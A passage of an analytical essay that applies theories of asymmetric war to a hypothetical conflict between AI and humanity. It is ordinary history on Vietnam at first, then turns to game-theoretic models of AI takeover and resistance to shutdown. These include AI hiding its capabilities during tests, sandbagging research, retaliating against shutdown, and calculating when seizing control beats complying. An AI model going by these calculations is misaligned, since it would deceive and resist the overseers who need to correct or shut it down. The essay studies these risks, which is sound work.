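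The United States could have escalated much further. It never invaded the North or used nuclear weapons, and even Rolling Thunder, its bombing of the North from 1965 to 1968, had a limited purpose. McNamara, then defence secretary, said in February 1966 that the United States did not mean to destroy or overthrow the northern government, only to end the insurgency that government was directing in the South.

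According to Arreguín-Toft, American leaders held back because they believed that using force in proportion to their interests might bring in China and lead to a third world war. China had already intervened in Korea, and by 1968 it had about 170,000 troops supporting North Vietnam. China and the Soviet Union, which also backed Hanoi, both had nuclear weapons. The United States therefore had escalation dominance over North Vietnam only while Hanoi's allies stayed out of the fighting.

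More of the same bombing was no easy solution either. American strategy assumed that Hanoi would stop supporting the southern insurgency once it had suffered enough casualties. By 1967 McNamara had concluded that reaching this breaking point, if there was one, would amount to virtual genocide.

The National Archives' *Vietnam War U.S. Military Fatal Casualty Statistics* list 58,220 American dead. Estimates of Vietnamese deaths vary widely, partly because American units had an incentive to report dead civilians as enemy soldiers. The lower figures below for communist troops and civilians come from the political scientist Guenter Lewy (1978), and the higher ones from the Vietnamese government (1995).

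| Group | Deaths | Period |
|---|---|---|
| American military | 58,220 | Whole war |
| South Vietnamese military | 254,256 recorded in combat | 1960–74 |
| North Vietnamese and Viet Cong military | 444,000 to 666,000 | 1965–74 |
| North Vietnamese and Viet Cong military | 1.1 million | 1955–75 |
| Vietnamese civilians | 405,000 to 627,000 | 1965–74 |
| Vietnamese civilians | 2 million | 1955–75 |

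By the lowest estimate, the communist side lost more than seven times as many soldiers as the United States, and by the Vietnamese government's figure, about nineteen times as many. It also drew its soldiers from a much smaller population.

### Unequal stakes

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975), published three months before Saigon fell, became the classic explanation of why the United States gave up. Mack began from the fact that the Vietnamese communists could not invade the United States. They could destroy American units in Vietnam, but they could not physically stop Washington from sending more, so they could win only if Washington lost the political will to continue the war. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger, who wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

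The war was total for the insurgents, who faced occupation, but limited for the United States, whose force in Vietnam even at its peak was only about a quarter of one per cent of the American population. A war for survival takes priority over everything else a government does, while a limited war has to compete with other uses of money and political support. As a limited war goes on, the people who pay higher taxes or face conscription ask why the sacrifice is necessary. The quarrel over the war then adds to its burden by getting in the way of everything else the government wants to do.

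Mack thought that stakes also shaped moral judgement and military discipline. The British public showed little outrage at the fire-bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, while the use of napalm in Vietnam caused widespread protest. He thought people question their own side's methods less when they believe their survival is at stake, not that the British were more callous. American soldiers fought well in the Second World War, but in the last years in Vietnam there were mutinies, mass desertion and murders of officers who sent their men on dangerous patrols.

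On this view, America's ability to escalate was partly a liability. An army can spread out to control territory, which exposes it to attack everywhere, or concentrate and leave territory unguarded. Sending more troops solves this problem but adds to the war's burden at home, while withdrawing them eases that burden but brings the problem back. Mack therefore argued that insurgents should try to provoke the stronger power into sending more forces.

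The Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam that began in January 1968, is his best evidence. The attackers suffered heavy losses, and the Americans won by the usual military measures. But President Johnson decided not to run for another term, and Washington for the first time turned down a military request for more resources, in this case about 200,000 men.

Critical risk helps explain why Washington would not invade the North, since Vietnam was not worth much risk of a war with China. But it does not explain why the Americans left, because they were responding to losses they were already bearing. Because its stakes were high, Hanoi could accept both more danger and more years of certain loss than Washington could.

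Some of Mack's cases fit his argument less well. Soviet troops crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, although neither country could have invaded the Soviet Union. Mack argued that Soviet leaders had a strong security interest in both countries and that the resistance collapsed too quickly for political will to weaken. This is plausible, but an analyst who can adjust estimates of the stakes after seeing who won can explain any result.

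Portugal was a better test because it was a dictatorship that did not tolerate popular opposition, and it was still fighting to keep its African colonies when Mack wrote his article. He argued that even there the war would divide the ruling elite. In April 1974, after he had finished the article but before it appeared, Portuguese officers overthrew the government, and the colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

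His account of Vietnam also has a weak point. McNamara had publicly denied any wish to overthrow the government in Hanoi, which could probably have survived by abandoning the war in the South. Arreguín-Toft attributes the North's resolve to nationalism and anger at the bombing. He also argues that the United States cared more than its strength would suggest. American leaders came to believe that their credibility everywhere depended on South Vietnam, much as Britain fought two small Boer republics in 1899 because it thought the sea route to India was at risk. The stakes in Vietnam may still have been unequal, but we cannot tell how much each side cared just by comparing their power.

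### How each side fought

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking or resisting its army, while an indirect approach tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does the latter through guerrilla war, and the stronger side through attacks on civilians, on the ground or by bombing, which he calls barbarism. If both sides choose the same approach, nothing shields the weaker one from the other's superior power, and it soon loses. If they choose different approaches, the war drags on, and the stronger side's public, which expected a quick victory, turns against it.

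He tested the theory on about 170 wars fought between 1800 and 1998, counting only those in which half the stronger side's power was still at least five times the weaker side's. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, while the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with different approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years, compared with 2.69 for the rest.

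Weaker sides have also won more often over time. Arreguín-Toft's book *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) extends the data to 200 wars, and the weaker side won 28.5 per cent of them.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

He sees this trend as evidence against Mack. If a large gap in power always produced the same gap in resolve, weaker sides should have won about as often in 1850 as in 1950. His explanation is that guerrilla war spread after 1945, when Mao Zedong's victory in China gave other insurgents a model, while the great powers trained for tank battles in Europe.

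His figures support only part of this. The two sides used different approaches in about 6 per cent of wars in the first period of his 2001 data and 22 per cent in the last. Since weaker sides won 63 per cent of such wars and 24 per cent of the rest, this shift would raise their share of victories by only about six percentage points, but the share rose by nearly forty. The percentages also imply that only 22 wars in the sample involved different approaches, and that weaker sides won about 14 of those and about 35 of the others. Most victories by the weak therefore came in wars that his theory predicted the stronger side would win. He also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which a stricter definition of victory for the weak would exclude.

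Vietnam itself was a mixture. Arreguín-Toft divides it into four contests that overlapped in time.

| Contest | American approach | Communist approach | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the North | Indirect | Direct, with fighters and air defences | North Vietnam |
| Battles between regular units | Direct | Direct | United States |
| Army sweeps against guerrillas | Direct | Indirect | Viet Cong |
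| Killing of Viet Cong leaders and forced resettlement | Indirect | Indirect | United States |

The results match the theory, but he had to average the four to classify the war as one of different approaches. He also holds that the United States had beaten the North militarily by 1969, and he agrees with Mack that American public opinion finally forced the withdrawal. The two explanations are connected, because strategy helps determine how long a war lasts, and unequal stakes matter more as it goes on.

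### Taking something and being given it

Patricia Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, asked instead what the stronger side wanted. A state can achieve some aims by brute force, such as seizing territory or removing a government. Other aims require coercion, which works only if the opponent chooses to comply. Schelling had drawn this distinction in the 1960s, and Sullivan used it to explain why strong states misjudge their wars.

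A government will not usually start a war in which it expects to lose more than it gains, so a strong state that gives up has probably underestimated its losses. It can count an enemy's tanks beforehand but can only guess how much suffering the enemy will put up with. That guess matters more, and is more likely to be wrong, when the state's aim depends on breaking the enemy's resolve.

Sullivan studied all 122 wars and military interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The strong state failed in 39 per cent of them, and in almost two-thirds of those where its aim required the other side's compliance, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*. In a follow-up study from 2008, summarised in the Scholars Strategy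 Network's list of her publications, *Patricia L. Sullivan*, interventions with aims that force could achieve lasted 15 months on average and succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Those that needed compliance lasted 36 months and succeeded less than half the time.

Her statistical model, which also accounts for each side's allies and whether the opponent is a state, a guerrilla movement or a terrorist group, was right in 80 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 61 per cent for simply predicting that the stronger side would always win. It estimated the American chance of success at 93 per cent in the 1991 Gulf War, where the aim was to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and the Soviet chance at 7 per cent in Afghanistan in the 1980s.

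The Iraq War that began in 2003 shows the difference within a single conflict. When the American aim was to remove Saddam Hussein's government, the success rate in the model was almost 70 per cent. When the aim changed to maintaining a new government that the population did not support, the rate fell to just under 26 per cent. American forces could kill insurgents, but as Sullivan said, others would replace them unless the population stopped supporting the insurgency.

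Sullivan also responds to the other two explanations, strategy and resolve. Strong states can absorb the losses from a bad strategy and switch to a better one, so strategy alone should not defeat them. Resolve alone would not have predicted the easy victory over Iraq in 1991, since many analysts had expected Iraq to fight hard. However, her own approach depends on judging what a state wanted from a war, and someone who knows that the war ended quickly may be more inclined to see that aim as one that force could achieve.

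Her explanation fits Vietnam well. The United States needed Hanoi to stop supporting the insurgency and needed people in the South to accept their government, and it could take neither by force. Conquering the North would have been closer to brute force, at least until the Americans had to govern it, but the United States ruled that out for fear of China. This links her explanation to Mack's, because the United States would not escalate to the level where its strength could have been decisive and was left with an aim that depended on how much Hanoi would endure.

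### Brute force and coercion in a conflict with AI

We can't use Sullivan's percentages to estimate the odds in a conflict with AI, because all her cases were fights between people, but the same distinction applies. Suppose a company decides to switch off an AI system that runs on the company's own servers. It has to cut the power, which doesn't require the system's agreement. Having a lot to lose from a shutdown would help the system only if it could stop the operators or retaliate against them for going ahead. Similarly, North Vietnam's resolve would have been useless without an army and places to hide it.

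An AI that broke into a data centre and took over the computers would not need consent either. The owners might care enormously about keeping them, but the quality of their security would matter more. The computers would still need electricity and repairs, though, and unless the AI had machines that could do the work, it would need people to cooperate. Like the Americans in Iraq, it might find the takeover much easier than keeping things running afterwards.

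| Aim | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|
| People switch off an AI on computers they control | Only that of their own staff |
| People remove copies of an AI from computers abroad | The owners and governments there |
| People get useful work from an unwilling AI | The AI's |
| An AI takes over computers | Nobody's, if it can get past the security |
| An AI keeps those computers running for years | The people who supply and repair them, unless machines can |

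Only whoever controls the hardware can shut down an AI by brute force. If copies of the AI were running in several countries, people trying to remove them would have to persuade or coerce other people. Arreguín-Toft says guerrillas need a sanctuary and a supportive population. A country that refused to remove the copies could be a sanctuary for them, and customers who relied on the AI might oppose a shutdown, much as villagers sheltered guerrillas.

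A developer can shut down an AI more easily than it can make the AI do good work. If a system held back effort or did research badly on purpose, its developer could threaten to shut it down, but carrying out the threat would not produce the research. The developer could also retrain the system without its consent, an option Washington never had with Hanoi. But it would have to find out whether the system had changed or had only learned to appear cooperative. Until the developer could tell, it would still depend on the system's cooperation.

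Dependence on an AI can also make resolve matter in a conflict that force could settle. If hospitals and banks relied on an AI, cutting its power might be technically easy but still do a lot of harm, and people would have to decide how much they were prepared to bear. Mack would expect them to unite against an AI that openly threatened their survival, as the British did against Nazi Germany. However, he stresses that political support depends on what people believe is at stake, whether or not they are right. If an AI gained power gradually and each loss seemed tolerable, many people might see the conflict as limited, and a government that wanted to shut the AI down would have to convince them that the harm was justified.

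## A model of war between AI and humanity

War destroys things that both sides want, so rational opponents should usually prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asked whether that would still hold if one side were an AI. Goldstein concluded that there is a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally. They might disagree about who would win, or distrust each other's promises because the AI was growing stronger. Once a war had begun, they might find no obvious place to stop it.

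Goldstein's paper concerns AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. The last condition most limits where the argument applies. A much weaker AI would pose little danger, and a vastly stronger one would have no reason to bargain, just as people don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. Goldstein describes a wide "middle" between these extremes, where an AI could launch cyberattacks, spread biological weapons or use armed drones but would still have to consider how people might respond.

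Goldstein intends his argument to cover a single AI system, many copies of one system or a coalition of different AIs. The AI side would not need a government, and he suggests that AIs might fight as guerrillas inside a weak state, but they would have to act together well enough to rival a human state. He treats humanity as a single party too, which is a large simplification. "Human-level" is a rough measure, since an AI could be better than any human hacker and still unable to repair a power line.

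### Why peace should be possible

Goldstein takes his model from the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to a costly and risky fight. For example, an AI and humans might be dividing resources worth 1 in total, with the winner of a war getting everything that survived it. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any split that gives each side more than 0.4, such as 0.5 each or 0.45 and 0.55, is better for both than war.

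More generally, let p be the AI's chance of winning and d the proportion of the resources that war would destroy. The AI expects p(1 − d) from war, and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a settlement that gives each side what it expects from war always leaves d to share between them.

Greater strength changes the terms of a settlement but still leaves room for one. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, it expects 0.56 from war and humans expect 0.24. Humans can still avoid war, but only by conceding at least 0.56. The danger comes when the existing division no longer matches the balance of power. An AI that holds 0.3 of the resources and expects 0.56 from fighting will want new terms. On this model, escalation dominance gives the stronger side a reason to demand more, but it leads to war only if something stops the two sides from reaching or keeping a deal.

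### Disagreement about who would win

Disagreement about p could stop them from settling. Suppose that war would still destroy a fifth of the resources, but each side thinks its own chance of winning is 60 per cent. Each then expects 0.48 from war, and they can still settle near the middle. If each thinks its chance is 65 per cent, each wants at least 0.52, and no division can satisfy both. The more destructive the war, the more overconfident both sides can be and still settle. If war would destroy half the resources, even two sides certain of winning would each expect only 0.5, so neither would lose by accepting an even split.

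Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds would be hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over information or control of computer networks, and there is little history of such conflicts to learn from. Weapons that kill people might do nothing to software. An AI's plans are hard to read from its internal workings, and it may behave differently in situations its developers didn't test.

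Goldstein acknowledges that two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. He expects disagreement because an AI might draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and because people are likely to be overconfident. Leaders who think of AI as a tool may not consider that it could fight them. If they were certain of winning a war that destroyed 20 per cent of the resources, they would offer the AI at most 20 per cent, and it would refuse unless it put its own chance of winning at 25 per cent or less.

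Bluffing makes this worse. Weak states usually bluff by posing as strong, but a strong AI could have a reason to pose as weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers a case where people halt any AI they know to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common, each does better by hiding its ability during tests, provided that what it loses by hiding is less than the value of continuing to run multiplied by the chance that hiding succeeds. This holds whether or not the AI's goals conflict with people's, so concealment would not prove that it was hostile. People would then underestimate the most capable systems, which are the most dangerous ones to misjudge.

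### Power shifts and the off-switch

Even if both sides agree on today's odds of winning a war, they may expect those odds to change. Goldstein describes two rounds of bargaining, where the winner of a war in the first round also takes the second round's resources. Some invented figures show how this can cause a war. Suppose the two sides divide resources worth 1 this year and again next year, and a war now would destroy a fifth of both years' resources. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning now but only a 10 per cent chance next year.

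War now is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to humans. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most everything this year, which is worth 1. Next year it will expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war, so it will leave them at most 0.28. Peace is worth at most 1.28 to humans, so they do better to attack.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 0.8 each year to war. Humans would get 1.6, and the AI would get 0.4 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from an early war. But the AI cannot credibly promise to keep this deal, because next year it will be strong enough to break it. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it.

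A smaller shift would not have the same effect. If humans' chance of winning fell from 70 to 30 per cent, war now would be worth 1.12 to them, but the AI could offer them up to 1.44. War is therefore the better choice only if the power shift is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting.

Goldstein thinks AI could grow this quickly. AI systems improve as developers train them with more data and computing power, and some abilities appear suddenly. AI may also speed up the development of better AI, which could then speed it up further. He thinks sudden jumps in ability may be among the most dangerous shifts in power, because rational opponents can sometimes keep bargaining through a gradual shift. States have fought to prevent much smaller changes. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI that expected people to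 attack it to stop its growth might strike first.

People may have a less violent choice, however. In Mohseni's model, they can halt the AI's development after the first round, and they do so if they expect later terms to be worse than the present ones. Both sides may still lose potential gains from continuing, but nobody has to fight. This only works if people can stop the development, which in practice might mean stopping every developer close to building such a system.

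Some bargains would change the balance of power. Suppose that an AI with a 50 per cent chance of winning agrees to an even split and also accepts an off-switch. If the switch cuts its chance to 10 per cent, the AI expects only 0.08 from war, and people could then offer it just 0.1. The AI can foresee this, so it has little reason to trust the promise of 0.5. Without the switch, people have a similar problem, since the AI could become stronger and demand more from them. Goldstein compares this with the Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria in 1967. Whoever held the high ground would have had a military advantage in any later dispute, including one over the high ground itself.

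A partial off-switch would not remove the difficulty, because even one that covered only half the AI's computers would shift some power to people. Similarly, a deal that let an AI improve itself a little would shift some power to the AI. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things the sides can't divide are really commitment problems, and the off-switch fits his argument well. People could compensate an AI for accepting an off-switch if the AI could trust them not to use it later to take the compensation back.

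Totschnig (2023) warned in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that attempts to control an AI might backfire. If humanity and the AI were vulnerable to each other, the AI might come to see people as a threat to its existence, and trying to control the AI could cause the catastrophe that control was meant to prevent. But building an AI without an off-switch would not solve the commitment problem, because people would still have to trust an AI whose power was growing.

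### The limits an AI might not share

Goldstein's third cause of war affects how far the fighting spreads. In the Korean War, each side had rear areas that the other could have bombed but left alone. Goldstein doubts that people and AI would have comparable targets to spare. Any general-purpose AI might join the fighting, so there may be no AI civilians whom people could spare in exchange for the safety of their own. A ban on biological weapons would likewise protect only people. An AI may also have no cities or land, and its data centres could be in human cities, where attacking them would kill large numbers of people. Distance weakens an army that has to cross an ocean but does little to software.

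Such a war would also have no Geneva Conventions and no precedent to show where either side might stop. Even tit for tat, treating an opponent as it has treated you, requires some way to respond in kind. Goldstein concludes that a conflict between AI and humans might move inescapably towards total war, in which each side tries to disable the other completely.

Goldstein suggests that nuclear weapons might be no more threatening to AI than other weapons are, but a nuclear explosion would wreck data centres and the power lines that supply them. Mutual limits also don't have to protect the same things on both sides, as the sparing of Manchuria and Japan showed. If an AI relied on a few large data centres, people could leave those alone for as long as the AI left hospitals and electricity grids alone.

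The AI's ability to copy itself makes such an exchange harder. If it could run on almost any computer, losing a data centre would hurt it much less than losing a city would hurt people. Its violations might also be hard to detect. American bombers could not have attacked Manchuria without everyone noticing, but a break-in at an electricity company might stay hidden for months, and investigators might not know who was responsible.

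### What dominance does to a limited war

Goldstein uses a simple game to show why obvious limits matter. Each side chooses between limited and total war, and the figures show how much each side values the result.

| | Humans choose limited war | Humans choose total war |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses limited war | 0.4 each | AI 0, humans 0.3 |
| AI chooses total war | AI 0.3, humans 0 | 0.1 each |

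Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back while the other does not gets nothing, so each wants to match what it expects the other to do. Let q be the probability that one side assigns to the other keeping the limit. Its average payoff is 0.4q if it also keeps the limit and 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) if it wages total war, so keeping the limit is better when q is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses the same kind of game for the earlier choice of whether to fight at all.

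Neither side has escalation dominance here, because Goldstein gives them the same payoffs. The following extension is not his, and its figures are invented. Suppose the AI acquires protected data centres and better weapons, so that it would get 0.45 if both sides fought a total war and 0.46 if it chose total war while humans held back. All other payoffs stay the same. Total war is now the AI's best choice whatever humans do, since it gets 0.46 instead of 0.4 if they hold back and 0.45 instead of 0 if they choose total war. Humans can see this, so they choose total war as well.

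Humans could restore the limit by offering the AI better terms. In Goldstein's game, a limited war leaves the two sides with 0.8 between them. If the AI gets 0.48 of this and humans get 0.32, both again prefer mutual restraint to the alternatives. But each side must also trust the other to keep the limit. If the AI thinks humans will keep it with probability q, it expects 0.48q from restraint and 0.46q + 0.45(1 − q) from total war. Restraint is better for the AI only if q is above 0.45/0.47, or about 96 per cent. Humans also need more confidence in the AI's restraint than before, because the limit is now worth less to them.

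| Terms of the limited war | How sure the AI must be of humans | How sure humans must be of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 each, before the AI gains its advantage | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 each, afterwards | No level is enough | 50% |
| AI 0.47, humans 0.33 | 98% | 77% |
| AI 0.48, humans 0.32 | 96% | 83% |
| AI 0.49, humans 0.31 | 94% | 91% |

Dominance therefore gives humans worse terms and makes the limit more fragile, but it does not make total war certain. Further concessions to the AI help only up to a point, because they give it more reason to hold back but give humans less. Once the AI's share reaches 0.5, humans get no more from keeping the limit than from breaking it first.

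The new terms also stand out less than an even split. By Schelling's reasoning, a dominant AI could therefore find it harder to get people to settle on a particular figure, even if both sides would accept any of several.

The AI needs so much confidence mainly because it gets nothing if it holds back and humans launch an all-out attack. If it could survive such an attack with an expected payoff of 0.4, it would need to be only about 71 per cent sure that humans would hold back. The ability to destroy an AI by surprise can therefore make it less willing to respect a limit. But protecting the AI from surprise attack would also defeat much of the purpose of an off-switch.

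### Would a powerful AI choose war?

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) recommends giving AIs legal freedoms, because an AI that can pursue its goals openly has less reason to deceive people. Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, also doubts that a powerful AI would try to take over the world, even if its goals conflicted with ours. An attempt could fail or be discovered too early, and it would destroy things the AI could use. The AI could instead get very rich by working and trading legally. Because people would be easy to defeat, they would pose little threat, and the AI would gain little by defeating them. An AI might also support property rights in general, because it would not want other AIs to take its own property.

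Goldstein's model already assumes that both sides lose less by compromising than by fighting, so Barnett's objection succeeds only if they can agree on the odds of winning and trust each other. Barnett sees no good reason to expect people and AI to fail at either. But he has conceded that a large, rapid transfer of power would be hard to arrange peacefully, which is close to Goldstein's point about power shifts.

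An AI may also come to lose less from war than people do. *AGI and War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that human work now produces most of what is valuable, so killing people destroys much of what a conqueror could gain. That would no longer be true if machines could do the work.

If the AI does prefer a deal, people still have to worry about its terms. The bargaining model gives the following limits.

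| Humans' chance of winning | Share that war would destroy | Least humans would accept | Most the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 1% | 1% | About 1% | About 2% |

A peaceful settlement is possible in every row, but in the last one humans keep hardly anything. These figures are also calculated as if every extra bit of resources were equally valuable to both sides, which leaves out much of the effect unequal stakes can have. Suppose humans need 30 per cent of the resources to survive. In the second row, the AI would concede at most 28 per cent, so humans would gain more from a one-in-ten chance of winning than from any peace the AI would offer. Very high human stakes could therefore cause a war where a deal is possible in the simpler model.

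Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. An AI that does not care about people will leave them resources only because it needs their cooperation or because they could damage it. If it would lose 10 per cent of its output without them, and they could destroy another 5 per cent, it will let them keep at most 15 per cent. Once machines replace human work, people can bargain only with their ability to do damage. Whether they would then be worse off than before AI depends on how much they need and whether the AI wants the same resources. Economic growth could reduce the share of output needed to support people, but an AI that didn't care about them and could find a use for any amount of land and energy would still have no reason to leave them any. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will become less dependent on people as it grows more capable.

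The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which considers an AI that cares nothing for people and can steal from them. The AI will trade instead if people can punish theft severely enough. If they cannot, they may be able to move to a rival AI's territory. Even an AI with no rivals will take only part of what people produce, like a ruler collecting taxes, if it cares enough about future income. If it does not, people can threaten to produce only enough to live on unless it pays in advance. The worst outcome in Thompson's model requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

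All of these protections except punishment depend on the AI wanting what people produce. Mohseni points out that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Thompson's account is therefore most persuasive for the period when AI still needs people. That period overlaps with the one Goldstein has in mind, and during it both sides have a reason to avoid a war that would interrupt trade.

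A different criticism is that "war" is the wrong word for what a vastly superior AI would do. It might disable its opponents before they could respond, or use the land and energy they needed. Goldstein agrees that his model would not apply in that case, which is why he limits it to AI of roughly human-level power. This limit creates a difficulty for his argument, because the fast growth that makes preventive war more likely in his model also shortens the time during which the model applies. If AI went from much weaker than people to much stronger within a few months, there might never be a war in his sense, while a change over decades would leave more time for a war but less reason to start one.

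### Could price lists and territory help?

Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause of war. He wants better measurements of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games involving AI, so that both sides can judge the odds more accurately. Measurement would help least if the AI knew that a high score would lead people to halt it. Mohseni therefore recommends that decisions to halt an AI not depend on its capability alone.

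To prevent sudden shifts in power, Goldstein would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. This deals directly with the commitment problem, since people have less reason to attack now if the AI will not be much stronger next year. But these restrictions would have to cover every leading developer, and an AI that wanted to improve itself would have a reason to evade them.

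Goldstein's most unusual proposals would create limits where none exist. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that nuclear powers publish "price lists" stating how they would retaliate for each attack. Goldstein adapts this by matching each human city with a cluster of the AI's computers. If the AI destroyed the city, humans would destroy the cluster. Both sides would know the rule beforehand, which would help make the limit clear without the rivers and borders that marked other limits.

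But the threat would have to be believable, and it might not be if the cluster stood in another city or ran hospitals and banks. People would also have to know how much the AI valued its computers. An AI with copies elsewhere might accept losing a cluster in exchange for a city, so it could use a badly chosen list to work out which attacks were worth the losses. Escalation dominance would make this more likely, because a dominant AI would expect to lose less if people carried out the threat.

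Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a physical territory, perhaps in Antarctica. The border would be easy to recognise, and a war over it might stay there. The AI would also have something to lose. But by his own reasoning, this bargain would shift power. If the territory had its own electricity and factories, the AI would depend less on people and would have a safe place from which to fight, as North Vietnam's forces did. If the territory still needed outside supplies, people would keep more influence, but the AI might not accept the deal as fair. In either case, copies of the AI running in other countries would make the border matter less.

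Some of the remedies conflict. Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, so that they would struggle to unite against people. But limiting a war requires someone on each side who can make that side observe the limit. If no AI could control the others, people might reach an agreement with one AI and then be attacked by another.

He would also encourage trade by giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. This could make peace more valuable, but only while people had something the AI wanted to buy, and it would not by itself make a growing AI's promises believable. *Freeing Thucydides* is optimistic that very capable AIs could solve that problem among themselves, perhaps by inspecting one another's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or by jointly training a successor to carry out an agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would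 AGIs engage in conflict?* warns that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they could do either, and people might not be able to check the results.

Better ways to make promises could also help an AI make threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" for this reason. An AI that could prove it was bound to keep a peace agreement could use the same method to prove it would retaliate if anyone tried to switch it off.

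## Shutting down an AI: which side has more to lose?

An AI that could commit itself to retaliating against a shutdown might have a strong reason to do so, because it could lose everything it values if shut down. People might lose far less by leaving it on, at least early in a dispute. By the logic of critical risk, the AI would then hold out longer than people would. But it wouldn't have this advantage if it didn't mind being shut down, or if it expected to keep running as long as it cooperated.

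### When yielding is as bad as losing

Suppose an AI values continued operation at 100 and deletion at 0. People will delete it if it yields or if it resists and fails, so Y and D are both 0, and its critical risk is (100 − 0)/(100 − 0), or 100 per cent. No threat of deletion can deter it, because it would be deleted even if it obeyed.

Powell (2003) argues in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* that brinkmanship requires an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in. Nuclear war is clearly such an outcome for nuclear powers, but an AI facing deletion may consider no outcome worse than giving in.

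Having nothing to lose would also change how the AI behaved during a crisis. States usually don't know how much risk their opponents will run. Powell modelled this uncertainty formally in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, and his later 2003 article compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which both bidders pay what the loser bid. A state holds back because it may run a risk and still lose. In one of his examples, a state that would accept a 10 per cent risk in return for certain victory runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. Such an AI has no reason for this caution. If people knew that it would never back down, they would gain nothing by slowly raising the pressure, and would have to either leave the AI running or remove it by force.

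People could restore deterrence by giving the AI something to lose. If they credibly promised to preserve a cooperative AI, perhaps by storing its weights and running it again later, yielding might be worth 50 to it, and its critical risk would fall to 50 per cent.

| Situation | W | Y | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People delete the AI whether it yields or fails | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
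| People will preserve it if it yields | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| The AI thinks there is an even chance that they will | 100 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| People will preserve it even if it resists | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Failed resistance also destroys something else it values | 100 | 0 | −100 | 50% |

The promise has to depend on what the AI does. If people would preserve the AI even after a failed revolt, D rises to 50 along with Y, and the AI again has nothing to lose by revolting. The promise also has to be believable. An AI can't hold people to a promise after they have switched it off, which is why an off-switch shifts power in Goldstein's model.

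The last row shows a harsher method, in which people threaten something the AI values besides itself, such as its finished work. This requires no promise, but people might have to destroy things they value too.

### Saklakov's model of confrontation

Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, from January 2026, works out when a self-interested AI would seize control to avoid a shutdown. In each time step, an AI that complies earns one unit of reward, and people then shut it down with a fixed probability. An AI that confronts them earns nothing in that step and takes a one-off penalty, C, but afterwards it runs forever without risk of shutdown. The AI discounts future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, it values a unit of reward in the next step at 0.99 of a unit now.

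If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, the AI has a 99 per cent chance of reaching the next step. Each step is therefore worth 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 times as much as the one before, and complying is worth

1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25.

Confrontation is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + … − C = 99 − C. The AI does better by confronting people if C is below 48.75. It would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1 per cent risk, because the risk recurs at every step and halves the value of its future.

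A less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9, would comply, but by a thin margin. Compliance is worth 9.17 to it and confrontation at most 9. Without the risk of shutdown, its future would be worth 10, so the risk reduces that value by 0.83, while a takeover would make it lose a whole step's reward. If it could take over in a tenth of a step without losing anything else, it would do so. Saklakov's own example with this discount factor uses a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, in which case the AI would give up as much as about 3.74 units to escape.

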